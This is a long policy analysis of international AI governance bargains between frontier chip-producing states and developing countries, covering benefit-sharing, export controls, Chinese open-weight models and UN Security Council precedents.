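In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A network of laboratories shares flu viruses with pandemic potential, and the companies that use the network pay a combined $28 million a year, about half of what it cost to run. A vaccine maker that receives the viruses also signs a contract with the WHO, under which the company can choose, for instance, to donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces or to reserve that share at an affordable price. The contracts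 bind the companies that sign them, although the framework is not a treaty.

Contracts signed before an emergency are better than appeals to generosity during one. But no flu pandemic has tested these contracts yet, and a government could still stop a factory on its territory from exporting the doses.

Governments are now trying to extend the trade beyond flu. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. Under it, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency and donate at least half of that. But the members left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and the treaty does not open for signature until they adopt the annex.

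WHO member states missed their first deadline, May 2026, for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and genetic databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group should report. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another two weeks of talks in November, members reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

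These exchanges are difficult partly because one side has to deliver first. A country that posts a virus's genetic sequence online hands over everything at once, while the vaccine it hopes for in return may be a year away. Developing countries would be in the same position under an AI regime that required licences and inspections immediately in exchange for a promise of computing power later.

### Chips for peace

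*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace offer to AI. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to common safety standards, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept all three.

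An intergovernmental body would negotiate standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to frontier hardware and software. States that gain most from AI would have to contribute to the benefits, which recipients could take as subsidised model access, help with adapting models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.

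O'Keefe wants likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when members design the benefits, and involved from the start in shaping the whole package. That would answer the complaint about who writes the rules better than any earlier arrangement did. But it is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the scheme could begin much like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the communist bloc. If the coalition writes the controls before inviting everyone else to discuss the benefits, Barbados will have had no part in designing the controls.

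*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter exchange. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Like the nuclear suppliers' conditions of 2011, this is a published standard, so newcomers such as Malaysia would know what they had to meet. Unlike the 2011 conditions, it would apply to ordinary products as well as the most sensitive ones.

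But Malaysian companies had been buying advanced chips for years before they needed a certificate, so a Malaysian minister might not see continued access as a benefit. The Montreal Protocol's fund, by contrast, gave countries something they had not had before. A regime that cuts off access to chips and then restores it for good behaviour relies on a threat, which may work but will be hard to present as benefit-sharing.

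*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of what could be shared. It groups the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. It also warns that frontier states may use the offers to pressure recipients, or may be least willing to share when AI matters most strategically. Existing programmes are small. The paper reports that the American export-credit bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 for low- and middle-income countries to buy American AI technology. At a price of roughly $30,000 each, that would finance fewer than 300 H100 chips.

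Later proposals are more detailed. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) argue that present trends could exclude billions of people from AI's benefits, and they set out a framework for balancing access with safety. No government has yet funded any of these proposals.

### Six things a coalition could share

The ratings in this table are judgements. They assume a recipient with a working electricity grid and some engineers.

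| What is shared | Value to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High | Low after delivery | High in large clusters |
| Hosted compute | High | High | Medium |
| Model access through an interface | Medium to high | Very high | Low to medium |
| Model weights | High with enough hardware | None | High for the most capable models |
| Money | High for poor states, low for rich ones | High for future payments only | Low |
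| Defensive tools | Medium, higher after an attack | Medium | Medium |

Chips are the most flexible of these, because the owner can use them to train a model, adapt one or run a hospital's software. The supplier can't take them back, but it can refuse to provide spare parts and newer chips. On-chip mechanisms might one day block certain uses remotely. Dennis and colleagues say such controls need much more research, and a buyer may well see them as the kill switch India complained about.

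Hosted compute, meaning time on somebody else's chips, spares the recipient the cost of a data centre. The operator can see who its customers are and how large their jobs are, and can stop suspicious jobs. Access through an interface gives more control to the supplier, who can filter requests and keep logs. It also reaches ordinary users soonest, if they can pay and get online. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. Prices for a given level of performance have since fallen steeply, but that helps only people with an internet connection, and in 2023 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online.

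Developing countries will not agree to much restraint in exchange for small grants of access. Muğurtay points out that free API keys for researchers and other small grants fall short of what these countries need. He also notes that African workers who label data for AI companies pay the same price as everyone else for the advanced versions of the tools they helped improve.

Nobody can recall published weights, so sharing them reassures recipients the most but is also the most dangerous option. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the shared weights or chips. A coalition could limit the danger by sharing only models that had passed tests for dangerous abilities, or by delaying the release of weights by a year or two. Good open-weight models are already free to download, so an older shared model would be worth having only if it was better than those.

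Sharing money instead of access to AI doesn't give anyone a tool for designing pathogens, and it lets a government that needs power lines more than chips buy power lines. But donors seldom give as much as they say they will. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. One alternative is the "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies may readily sign such a commitment while the profits are distant and regret it later. OpenAI, for example, began with a cap on investors' returns but by early 2025 was planning to move away from it.

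Defensive tools include software that finds and repairs security flaws, and systems that spot outbreaks in public-health data. Sharing them carries some risk, because a program that finds flaws also helps attackers. But the giver gains too, because a hospital network in Jakarta that resists infection cannot pass it on. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the United States sharing its data on objects in orbit, even with China, to prevent collisions. A recipient can trust this kind of benefit more than a favour, because the giver would harm itself by stopping.

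### Access that the giver can take back

The forms of access in the table that are easy to withdraw are the safest to give, because the supplier can cut them off in response to theft, misuse or a broken promise. But the risk of withdrawal makes them worth less to a government that fears losing them through no fault of its own.

That fear has some historical basis. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), a feature in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, connects American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme with the brief ban on foreign users of two AI models in June 2026. It says of the nuclear knowledge that "Expertise was never really shared. It was leased". The article passes over Pakistan's own actions, which included building a nuclear bomb. Its complaint about AI is stronger, because a Pakistani university that lost access to the models in June had done nothing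 to cause the ban.

Some invented figures show how the fear of a cut-off affects the price. Suppose hosted AI is worth $100 million a year to a country, and the restraint it owes in return costs $40 million, leaving a gain of $60 million. If a sudden cut-off would cost $500 million because tax offices and hospitals depend on the service, the deal is worth taking only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 12%. A standby system that costs $20 million a year would lower the gain to $40 million. But if it also reduced the damage to $200 million, the country could tolerate a yearly risk of up to 20%.

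More generous access can make a recipient more nervous, because the more it uses the service, the more a cut-off would hurt. Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that if a frontier state withdrew promised benefits that another country had planned around, that country could end up more dependent and vulnerable than before the offer.

The same dependence is useful to suppliers. Miller's finding about sanctions suggests that states behave more carefully when they have something to lose. A coalition that gave every recipient a permanent, unconditional supply would lose that influence and have no quick way to respond if a government let criminals into its data centre. The realistic aim is to make arbitrary withdrawal difficult while keeping justified withdrawal possible.

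### Guarantees, second suppliers and shared machines

A guarantee of access could set different rules for emergencies and other disputes. The supplier could suspend a service immediately if it found evidence of a planned attack, but the suspension would lapse after, say, thirty days unless a panel on which recipients held half the seats confirmed it. The supplier would have to give a year's notice before ending the service for any other reason. It could also pay a deposit, which it would forfeit if it broke these terms.

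The hardest part would be getting the United States to accept the panel, since it and the other Australia Group members refused to give an outside body a similar say over their licences. A written guarantee without a panel or a deposit would be little better than the promise of fuel for Tarapur. The Montreal clause offers an easier alternative, which is to let recipients suspend their own duties when the benefits stop. No judge would have to give orders to a powerful government, but the controls would weaken when relations were worst.

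Having several suppliers protects a government from being cut off only if they can make decisions independently. A ministry that rents from both Amazon and Microsoft is protected against a technical failure or a price rise, but a single order from Washington could stop both services. Japanese or Dutch operators would be somewhat more independent, though they too buy most of their chips from Nvidia. A second supplier in China would be fully independent. For many governments, the most practical protection is probably to combine hosted models with a weaker open-weight model on their own machines. If the hosted service stopped, a tax office, for example, would keep working, but more slowly.

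The third remedy is for countries to own the computers together. Dennis and colleagues mention regional compute "banks" and compare a shared pool with CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly pay for machines that none would build alone. A group of African governments and donors could own a data centre in Nairobi and allocate its time by published rules. Decisions would require majorities of both groups, as they do in the Montreal fund. The operator would log large jobs, which would make misuse easier to detect than if each government had its own cluster.

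A joint centre would have to run all the time, because AI chips stored for emergencies would be badly out of date within a few years, whereas uranium in a Kazakh warehouse will be as good in twenty years as it is now. The owners would have to keep buying replacements, and for the foreseeable future those would come from companies subject to American export licensing. Joint ownership could protect members from losing the machines they already had, but the coalition would also have to promise them the next generation of chips to keep them from falling behind. It could do so, for instance, by granting licences several years ahead for a fixed amount of computing power.

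## What states could do if they refused

A government that distrusted the coalition's promises, or never received any, could refuse to take part. Its refusal would matter only if it could get AI elsewhere or controlled something the coalition needed, such as a port, a mine or a vote.

### Chinese models without Chinese chips

Chinese open-weight models are the best alternative to American AI, and many people already use them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reports that the Chinese share on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, rose from under 15% to over 54% in the year to September 2026. But OpenRouter's customers are developers everywhere,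 so this figure is weak evidence about developing countries.

EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* reports Microsoft's estimates that, at the end of 2025, DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, but only 11 to 14% in parts of Africa, including Ethiopia and Uganda. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Belarus or Cuba. People evidently turn to DeepSeek in large numbers when they can't easily get American products, which should encourage a government thinking of refusing. In Ethiopia and Uganda, where both are available, most users still choose something other than DeepSeek. Some of that may be habit, but it suggests that users would be worse off without American services.

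Governments use Chinese models too. Singapore's national AI programme relies on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei distributes DeepSeek across Africa, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Singapore chose Qwen even though it could buy any American service.

A country needs few chips to run one of these models for its own officials, though serving its whole population would take far more. Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven could hold one copy, and an operator would normally use eight. A finance ministry could therefore keep a good model running on chips it already owned, and no foreign government could switch it off.

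The model would still age, and its replacement would depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish model weights. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that the newer Kimi K3 rivals leading American systems on several benchmarks. But Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the Chinese government may not keep supporting open-weight development. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero says that developers can't charge much for published weights because anyone can run them.

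China has far less to offer in chips, because Huawei produces much less AI compute than Nvidia. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips there. The United States had warned that month that using Ascend chips could breach its export controls, even outside China. A government that refused an AI regime could expect similar pressure over any Chinese chips it managed to buy.

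### What the Shanghai organisation has delivered

China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization for countries that want an alternative. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and eight more soon joined them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37. They include Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, three of the five countries on the American chip list of November 2026, as well as South Africa, Kenya and Pakistan. India, the DR Congo, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on SESEC's list.

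The organisation's priorities are training and technical cooperation, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these guarantees a supply of chips or models. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European think tank CEIAS, found little information about its funding and thought the organisation mostly repackaged what China was already doing with individual countries.

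At the Shanghai conference where the organisation debuted, President Xi promised 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, regional cooperation centres, and help for 30 countries in using a Chinese weather-warning system, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). Divided among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the training would come to about eight places per country per year. CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that in September he also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These are all announcements, whereas people in Ethiopia are already using DeepSeek.

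Joining the Chinese organisation may still have consequences. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Washington had drafted, but not sent, a letter telling 35 partner countries to choose the American coalition over the Chinese organisation. By October, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (ABC News, 2026), the State Department was saying openly that trusted partners in Pax Silica could not be "substantively engaging" in a competing vision. Analysts had already warned that joining could limit Indonesia's access to American models, as *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reported. But membership does not explain the November chip list, which includes the non-members Singapore and Thailand and omits the members Kenya and South Africa.

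Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks. It has minerals and cheap electricity, and it has signed a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia. Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. For now, then, a country that both sides want can avoid choosing between them. But Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, called Kazakhstan's position "very precarious".

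### India and the Gulf as suppliers

According to Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026), India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer, which gives developing countries more choice. Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026) notes that India presents itself as a voice for smaller developing countries but has neither America's leading AI companies nor China's know-how and rare earths. One of India's best-established technology exports is MOSIP, a non-AI, open-source identity system from Bangalore that the Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used.

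The United Arab Emirates has more money. It has published open-weight models called Falcon, and in November 2025 it promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could run AI services for customers across Asia and Africa, and expects them to do so as American partners.

That limits their value to a country that has refused. A Kenyan company renting compute in Abu Dhabi would be less dependent on Amazon, but the chips would still come from Nvidia under American rules, and the Emirates would risk their own supply by helping Kenya defy the coalition. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from India's and the Emirates' experience that most nations need not rely on the United States or China, but that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for them. India and the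 Emirates are therefore unlikely to be able to provide it to Kenya.

### Why chip controls need local police

A country that hosts data centres has stronger leverage. For example, once a chip has landed in Malaysia, American officials depend on Malaysian ones. *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites an expert who describes Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as transhipment networks.

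In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would end up with their servers. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone to Malaysia. Prosecutors relied on Singapore's fraud law, not American export rules, and local police carried out the searches. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over Nvidia chips that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Thailand. All four lived in the United States, which made it much easier to bring them to court. If the buyer, the broker and the warehouse had all been in Malaysia, Washington could have blacklisted the companies, but it could not have searched the warehouse.

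A host country could therefore seriously weaken the controls just by not cooperating. Its customs officers could stop sharing shipping records, or its prosecutors could decline to bring cases. It could also keep inspectors out of data centres, so that nobody outside knew which customers were renting the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that people tend to exploit gaps between national rules to get round them. If Malaysia ignored a compute rule, it would leave a large gap, even if Germany and Japan applied the rule perfectly.

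Some technical remedies would make the coalition less dependent on hosts. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. A location signal might show that a chip had left Johor, but it could not identify the customer using a chip that stayed there, and someone would still have to recover the missing hardware. The State Department is also paying for local cooperation and, according to Tanner and colleagues, has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to track chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs.

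The host's leverage also shrinks over time, because the coalition can stop further shipments. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing about two and a half times a year, roughly the recent rate for sales, the share held by a host that receives no new chips for two years will fall to about a sixth of what it was. The host could seize the chips already on its soil, but doing so would scare off other investors and make spare parts hard to get.

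The hosts also differ in what they can offer. Singapore's main assets are its company registry and courts, because most chips sold through Singapore offices never enter the country. Thailand and Indonesia have ports and growing data-centre industries, but so far they are less important hosts than Malaysia. Brazil is far from the main smuggling routes, so it has less to offer in enforcement than as a large market with plenty of renewable power.

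The Gulf states probably have the strongest position, because they have energy and capital that American companies want. Chinese companies have also spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecom networks there, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). But some Gulf firms have already turned towards American partners to get chips, and would lose a great deal by reversing course.

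### Cobalt is the wrong metal

The DR Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price more than doubled. Most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, so these restrictions give the country power over battery makers, but AI chips need very little of the metal. Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the output, so an embargo meant to punish the chip-producing coalition would hurt China first. The Congolese government would also lose some of its most important export revenue.

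Tantalum would be a better choice, because electronics makers use it in the small capacitors on circuit boards. But rebels seized one of the Democratic Republic of Congo's main tantalum mines, at Rubaya, in 2024, so the government can't easily cut off the supply. South Africa has firmer control of its minerals and mines most of the world's ruthenium, which manufacturers use in data-centre hard disks. An embargo could raise the cost of storage, but it would not stop anyone from training a model, and South Africa needs buyers for its platinum, which comes from the same mines.

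China's experience suggests that mineral leverage works when a country has few competitors in refining and can withstand a temporary loss of sales, and the DR Congo meets neither condition. China met both in October 2025, when it announced much wider controls on rare earths, which it mines and of which it refines nearly all of the world's supply. Within weeks Washington agreed to suspend for a year a rule that had extended its export controls to many companies' subsidiaries, and China suspended the new controls in return.

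Minerals are more useful for bargaining over investment. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters there to get the ore. The Congolese government could similarly ask for a refinery or a power station in return for joining an AI regime. A threat to withhold cobalt would be less believable.

### Seven abstentions and sixty-five votes against

Developing countries' votes matter only if the coalition wants a universal rule. Seven elected members of the Security Council could then block it by abstaining or voting no. Seven could have blocked Resolution 1540 this way in 2004, but all of them voted for it. To block a new rule, the seven would have to stay together while the permanent members offered each of them something to change its vote.

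States that refused could try to block funds for an AI inspectorate in the General Assembly, where Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members voting for budget decisions. If all 193 members voted, 65 votes against would be enough, which is about half the membership of the Group of 77. But the Group is often divided, and the coalition could pay for the inspectors through voluntary contributions.

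Blablová thinks the Shanghai organisation could give China a lasting group of supporters for its positions at the UN. That could help members coordinate their votes and obtain better terms. It would not help them much against an export control like the November 2026 rule, which the United States did not put to a vote.

### Agreeing and doing little

A government could also accept the rule and barely apply it, as many did with Resolution 1540. Malaysia took six years to pass an export-control law, and even a delay like that would matter more for AI, because a company might replace every chip in a data centre in that time.

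Malaysia, for example, could require licences for large data centres but give the licensing office only four employees and carry out no inspections. Its ministers could keep attending meetings and asking for training. The coalition could easily identify an open refusal, but it would have trouble telling whether four inspectors were stalling or overworked. It would hesitate to punish a government that might be doing its best, especially if other developing countries were in the same position.

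Signing an agreement and passing the required laws, but barely enforcing them, is probably the easiest way to resist, but it depends on nobody finding a serious violation. If investigators traced an attack to a data centre that the government's licensing office had approved without a visit, the government would look worse than one that had never signed. The coalition could also ask for evidence of enforcement, such as the number of inspections or prosecutions, and release each year's chips only after an audit. That would give it leverage only over countries that buy the chips.

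### What the coalition can withhold

Chips are the coalition's main asset, but cloud services and office software can be cut off faster, within hours. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not imposed those sanctions. Nayara lost access to email and its own data, went to court in Delhi, and had its services back within days. A country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on American cloud services could face similar disruption, and would have good reason to hesitate before refusing.

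Financial pressure can influence governments that never agreed to the rules. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries whose enforcement it considers weak. Foreign banks then usually check those countries' customers more closely. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in March 2022, brought more cases and issued more fines, and came off in February 2024. The task force judges enforcement as well as laws, so a similar list for AI compute could put pressure on a country that passes a law but doesn't enforce it.

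Development finance could serve as a reward. Ratna's opinion piece *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy* describes how the American government is using its development bank and export-credit agency to make American AI cheaper to adopt. Microsoft has said it will invest about $50 billion in AI infrastructure across developing countries by 2030. This too is only an announcement, but a country that refused could lose its share before construction began. It could also lose sales in the American market, which the Bureau of Industry and Security hinted at in November by mentioning import restrictions.

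Using these measures would also hurt the coalition. Every cut-off gives other governments a reason to keep a Chinese model on their own machines, and American companies would lose customers they have spent years winning. The members might not act together either, since Japan and the Netherlands have their own exporters to protect and may be reluctant to punish Indonesia over a rule they consider badly drafted. The threat is strongest against one or two isolated countries. If thirty refused at once, cutting them all off would make Chinese models much more attractive.

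### Malaysia and Uganda

The effect of refusal would therefore vary greatly. If Malaysia rejected a rule on large data centres, the coalition would no longer be able to monitor one of the largest concentrations of AI chips in the developing world. It would have to negotiate, accept the gap, or stop supplying a country where American companies have invested billions. Malaysia would also lose investment and jobs, so both sides would have strong reasons to settle.

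Uganda chairs the Non-Aligned Movement, which gives it a more prominent voice than Malaysia at the UN, but it has very little AI compute. If its parliament refused to license large data centres, the refusal would affect few or none. A Ugandan company that wanted a large cluster would have to rent one abroad, where the host's rules would apply. Ugandan officials could speak against the controls and organise votes, but they could do little to stop the controls from working.

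Misuse of an already published model is an exception, because a criminal group might need only eight chips to run one, far too few for a rule on large data centres to cover. Police in Uganda could then matter as much as police in Malaysia. The coalition would need Uganda's help with investigations more than its signature on a chip-licensing treaty, and Uganda could reasonably ask for training and equipment in return.

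### If China also wanted controls

All these calculations change if China also wants binding controls. In July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he opposed attempts to stretch national security too far (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). In September he told President Trump that the two countries should "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Their summit produced only a formal dialogue and a communication channel, so an agreement on models was still a long way off.

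An attack carried out with a Chinese open-weight model could push China toward joining the controls. China would face pressure to stop its companies from publishing more capable models, and it might welcome a rule that also restrained American companies. Countries that had refused the regime would keep the copies they already had, but they would get no new Kimi or DeepSeek models to replace them. They would also lose the protection of China's veto. China already belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group while supporting complaints about nuclear restrictions, and it could conceivably take a similar position on AI.

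China would lose something by doing this, because it has told developing countries that open models are a public good, and many joined its organisation partly for that reason. It might therefore insist on a high threshold that left most Chinese models free to download, or on extra help for countries that lost access. Developing countries would benefit from either, but Washington and Beijing would negotiate the terms.

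## Whether binding controls would be accepted after an attack

By early December 2026, no AI-enabled attack had killed large numbers of people. Attackers already use AI to break into computers, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed "dangerous" Chinese models for some of these cyberattacks. But Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council in September, he still described biological weapons made with AI as a potential risk. Governments have therefore never had to vote on AI controls in the weeks after a mass killing, though they voted on terrorism in those conditions in 2001.

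### Seventeen days in September 2001

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The meeting took about five minutes, with no speeches. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny terrorists shelter and tighten border checks. It gave governments 90 days to report, half the time it later allowed under Resolution 1540.

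The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed what governments would agree to. Much of Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted later that month, came from a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing. The treaty had been open for signature for twenty months and had four of the 22 parties it needed to enter into force. It reached 22 within about six months of the Council's vote. Seven of the Council's fifteen members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement: Bangladesh, Colombia, Jamaica, Mali, Mauritius, Singapore and Tunisia. The resolution needed nine votes, so these seven could have defeated it by abstaining together, but they all voted for it.

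Sympathy for the victims was only part of the reason governments accepted Security Council Resolution 1373 after the September 11 attacks. Russia was fighting in Chechnya and China was worried about separatists in Xinjiang, so both had uses for a worldwide duty to suppress terrorism. Many other governments were glad to give their police and finance ministries more power. The resolution took no technology away from anyone. It also left terrorism undefined, so the Council avoided an argument that had held up a general treaty on terrorism for years, and each government could decide whom to pursue.

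Well over a hundred states had reported by the end of January 2002, and by mid-2003 all 191 UN members had submitted at least one report. A year after Resolution 1540, only 112 had done so. The recent attack, along with American pressure, probably explains much of the difference. The Financial Action Task Force also adopted standards on terrorist financing in October 2001, so a country that ignored the subject risked trouble with foreign banks.

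Compliance looked worse once the Council's counter-terrorism committee began asking about enforcement, and fewer states answered its later rounds of questions. Some governments lacked the lawyers and bank supervisors they needed, while others had passed a law and lost interest. In early 2004 the committee's chairman, Inocencio Arias of Spain, told the Council that implementation had run into serious problems. In March of that year the Council created a permanent staff of experts, who could visit countries with their consent.

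Other governments used the new laws too eagerly. In 2012 Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws since the attacks, and found many of the laws broad enough to use against protesters or journalists. The Council had told states in 2003 that their measures must respect human rights, but by then many of the laws were in force. A similar rush to ban "dangerous AI use" could produce a law that a government used to punish a critic for using a chatbot.

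The complaint that the Council was legislating for the world also came late. Hardly anyone had time to make it in September 2001, but critics made it at length when the sponsors of Resolution 1540 tried the same method. Diplomats have now seen the method twice, so they would probably object sooner to a third attempt, even after an attack.

### Vetoes that nobody threatened in 2001

All five permanent members wanted Resolution 1373, but they disagree about whether the Council should make rules on AI at all. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", Global Times reports. On 19 November, at talks with President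 Xi in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Russia objects for different reasons. Its deputy ambassador told the Council in September that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says Russia has long held that Council work on AI would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN. Russia could drop an objection about the choice of forum more easily than one about its own weapons or companies. It could also accept a Council decision that, like Resolution 1540, left each government to write its own law.

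China is more favourable to rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. But China would almost certainly veto a text that required every state to enforce the American chip restrictions.

The American position may be less fixed than it sounds. The Stimson Center points out that Washington took a different tone when it hosted a Council debate on AI less than a year before it began rejecting global governance there. In July 2001, the Bush administration rejected inspections under the biological weapons protocol, but nine weeks later it sponsored Resolution 1373, which mostly called on other governments to adopt measures that Washington already had or wanted. The Trump administration could similarly support a worldwide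 ban on AI-assisted weapons work while vetoing any limit on American training runs. Other governments would then have good reason to complain that the United States accepts global rules only for everyone else.

A few members have taken early steps toward a Council role. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued in September that AI puts dual-use expertise in chemistry, biology and computer intrusion within more people's reach, which would bring it under the Council's mandate. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that four Council members, all European (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece), had issued on 31 December 2025.

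Security Council members find it difficult to agree even on non-binding texts. For the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, they prepared their first formal statement on terrorism in five years, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions tense talks over the statement's wording on new technology.

The Council would also have less existing text to copy. In 2001 the drafters could borrow from a treaty that governments had already negotiated. No treaty defines a large training run or specifies which models are too dangerous to publish, and 17 days is not long enough to settle either question.

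### Proposals already in circulation

Amodei made three proposals to the Council in September. The first was for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most capable models and check that others were keeping their commitments. The third was for common standards for testing models, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

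The narrow ban would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons with any tool, and Resolution 1540 obliges them to outlaw the same work by terrorists. A new agreement would matter mainly if it put duties on AI companies, for example to keep records of suspicious requests and hand them to the police. Verification would change much more, because the American and Chinese governments would have to let somebody examine their countries' models.

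Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing of advanced models before companies deploy them, with independent evaluators, and for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

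The published list of signatories has twenty countries and the European Commission. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are on it, so support is not limited to Europe and its close allies. But the list includes only five of the Non-Aligned Movement's 120 members, and India, Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia are not on it. The Netherlands is the only member of the chip-producing coalition that signed, and China did not sign.

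AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the appeal as a call for binding safety measures. The testing would be mandatory, but the signatories have not bound themselves to anything, and few of them have companies that would have to submit a frontier model. The appeal does not mention chip licences, limits on training or open-weight models. President Ruto's signature is therefore good evidence that Kenya would support testing of other countries' models. It is much weaker evidence that Kenya would accept restrictions on its own access, especially as the signatories ask governments not to widen the gap between countries.

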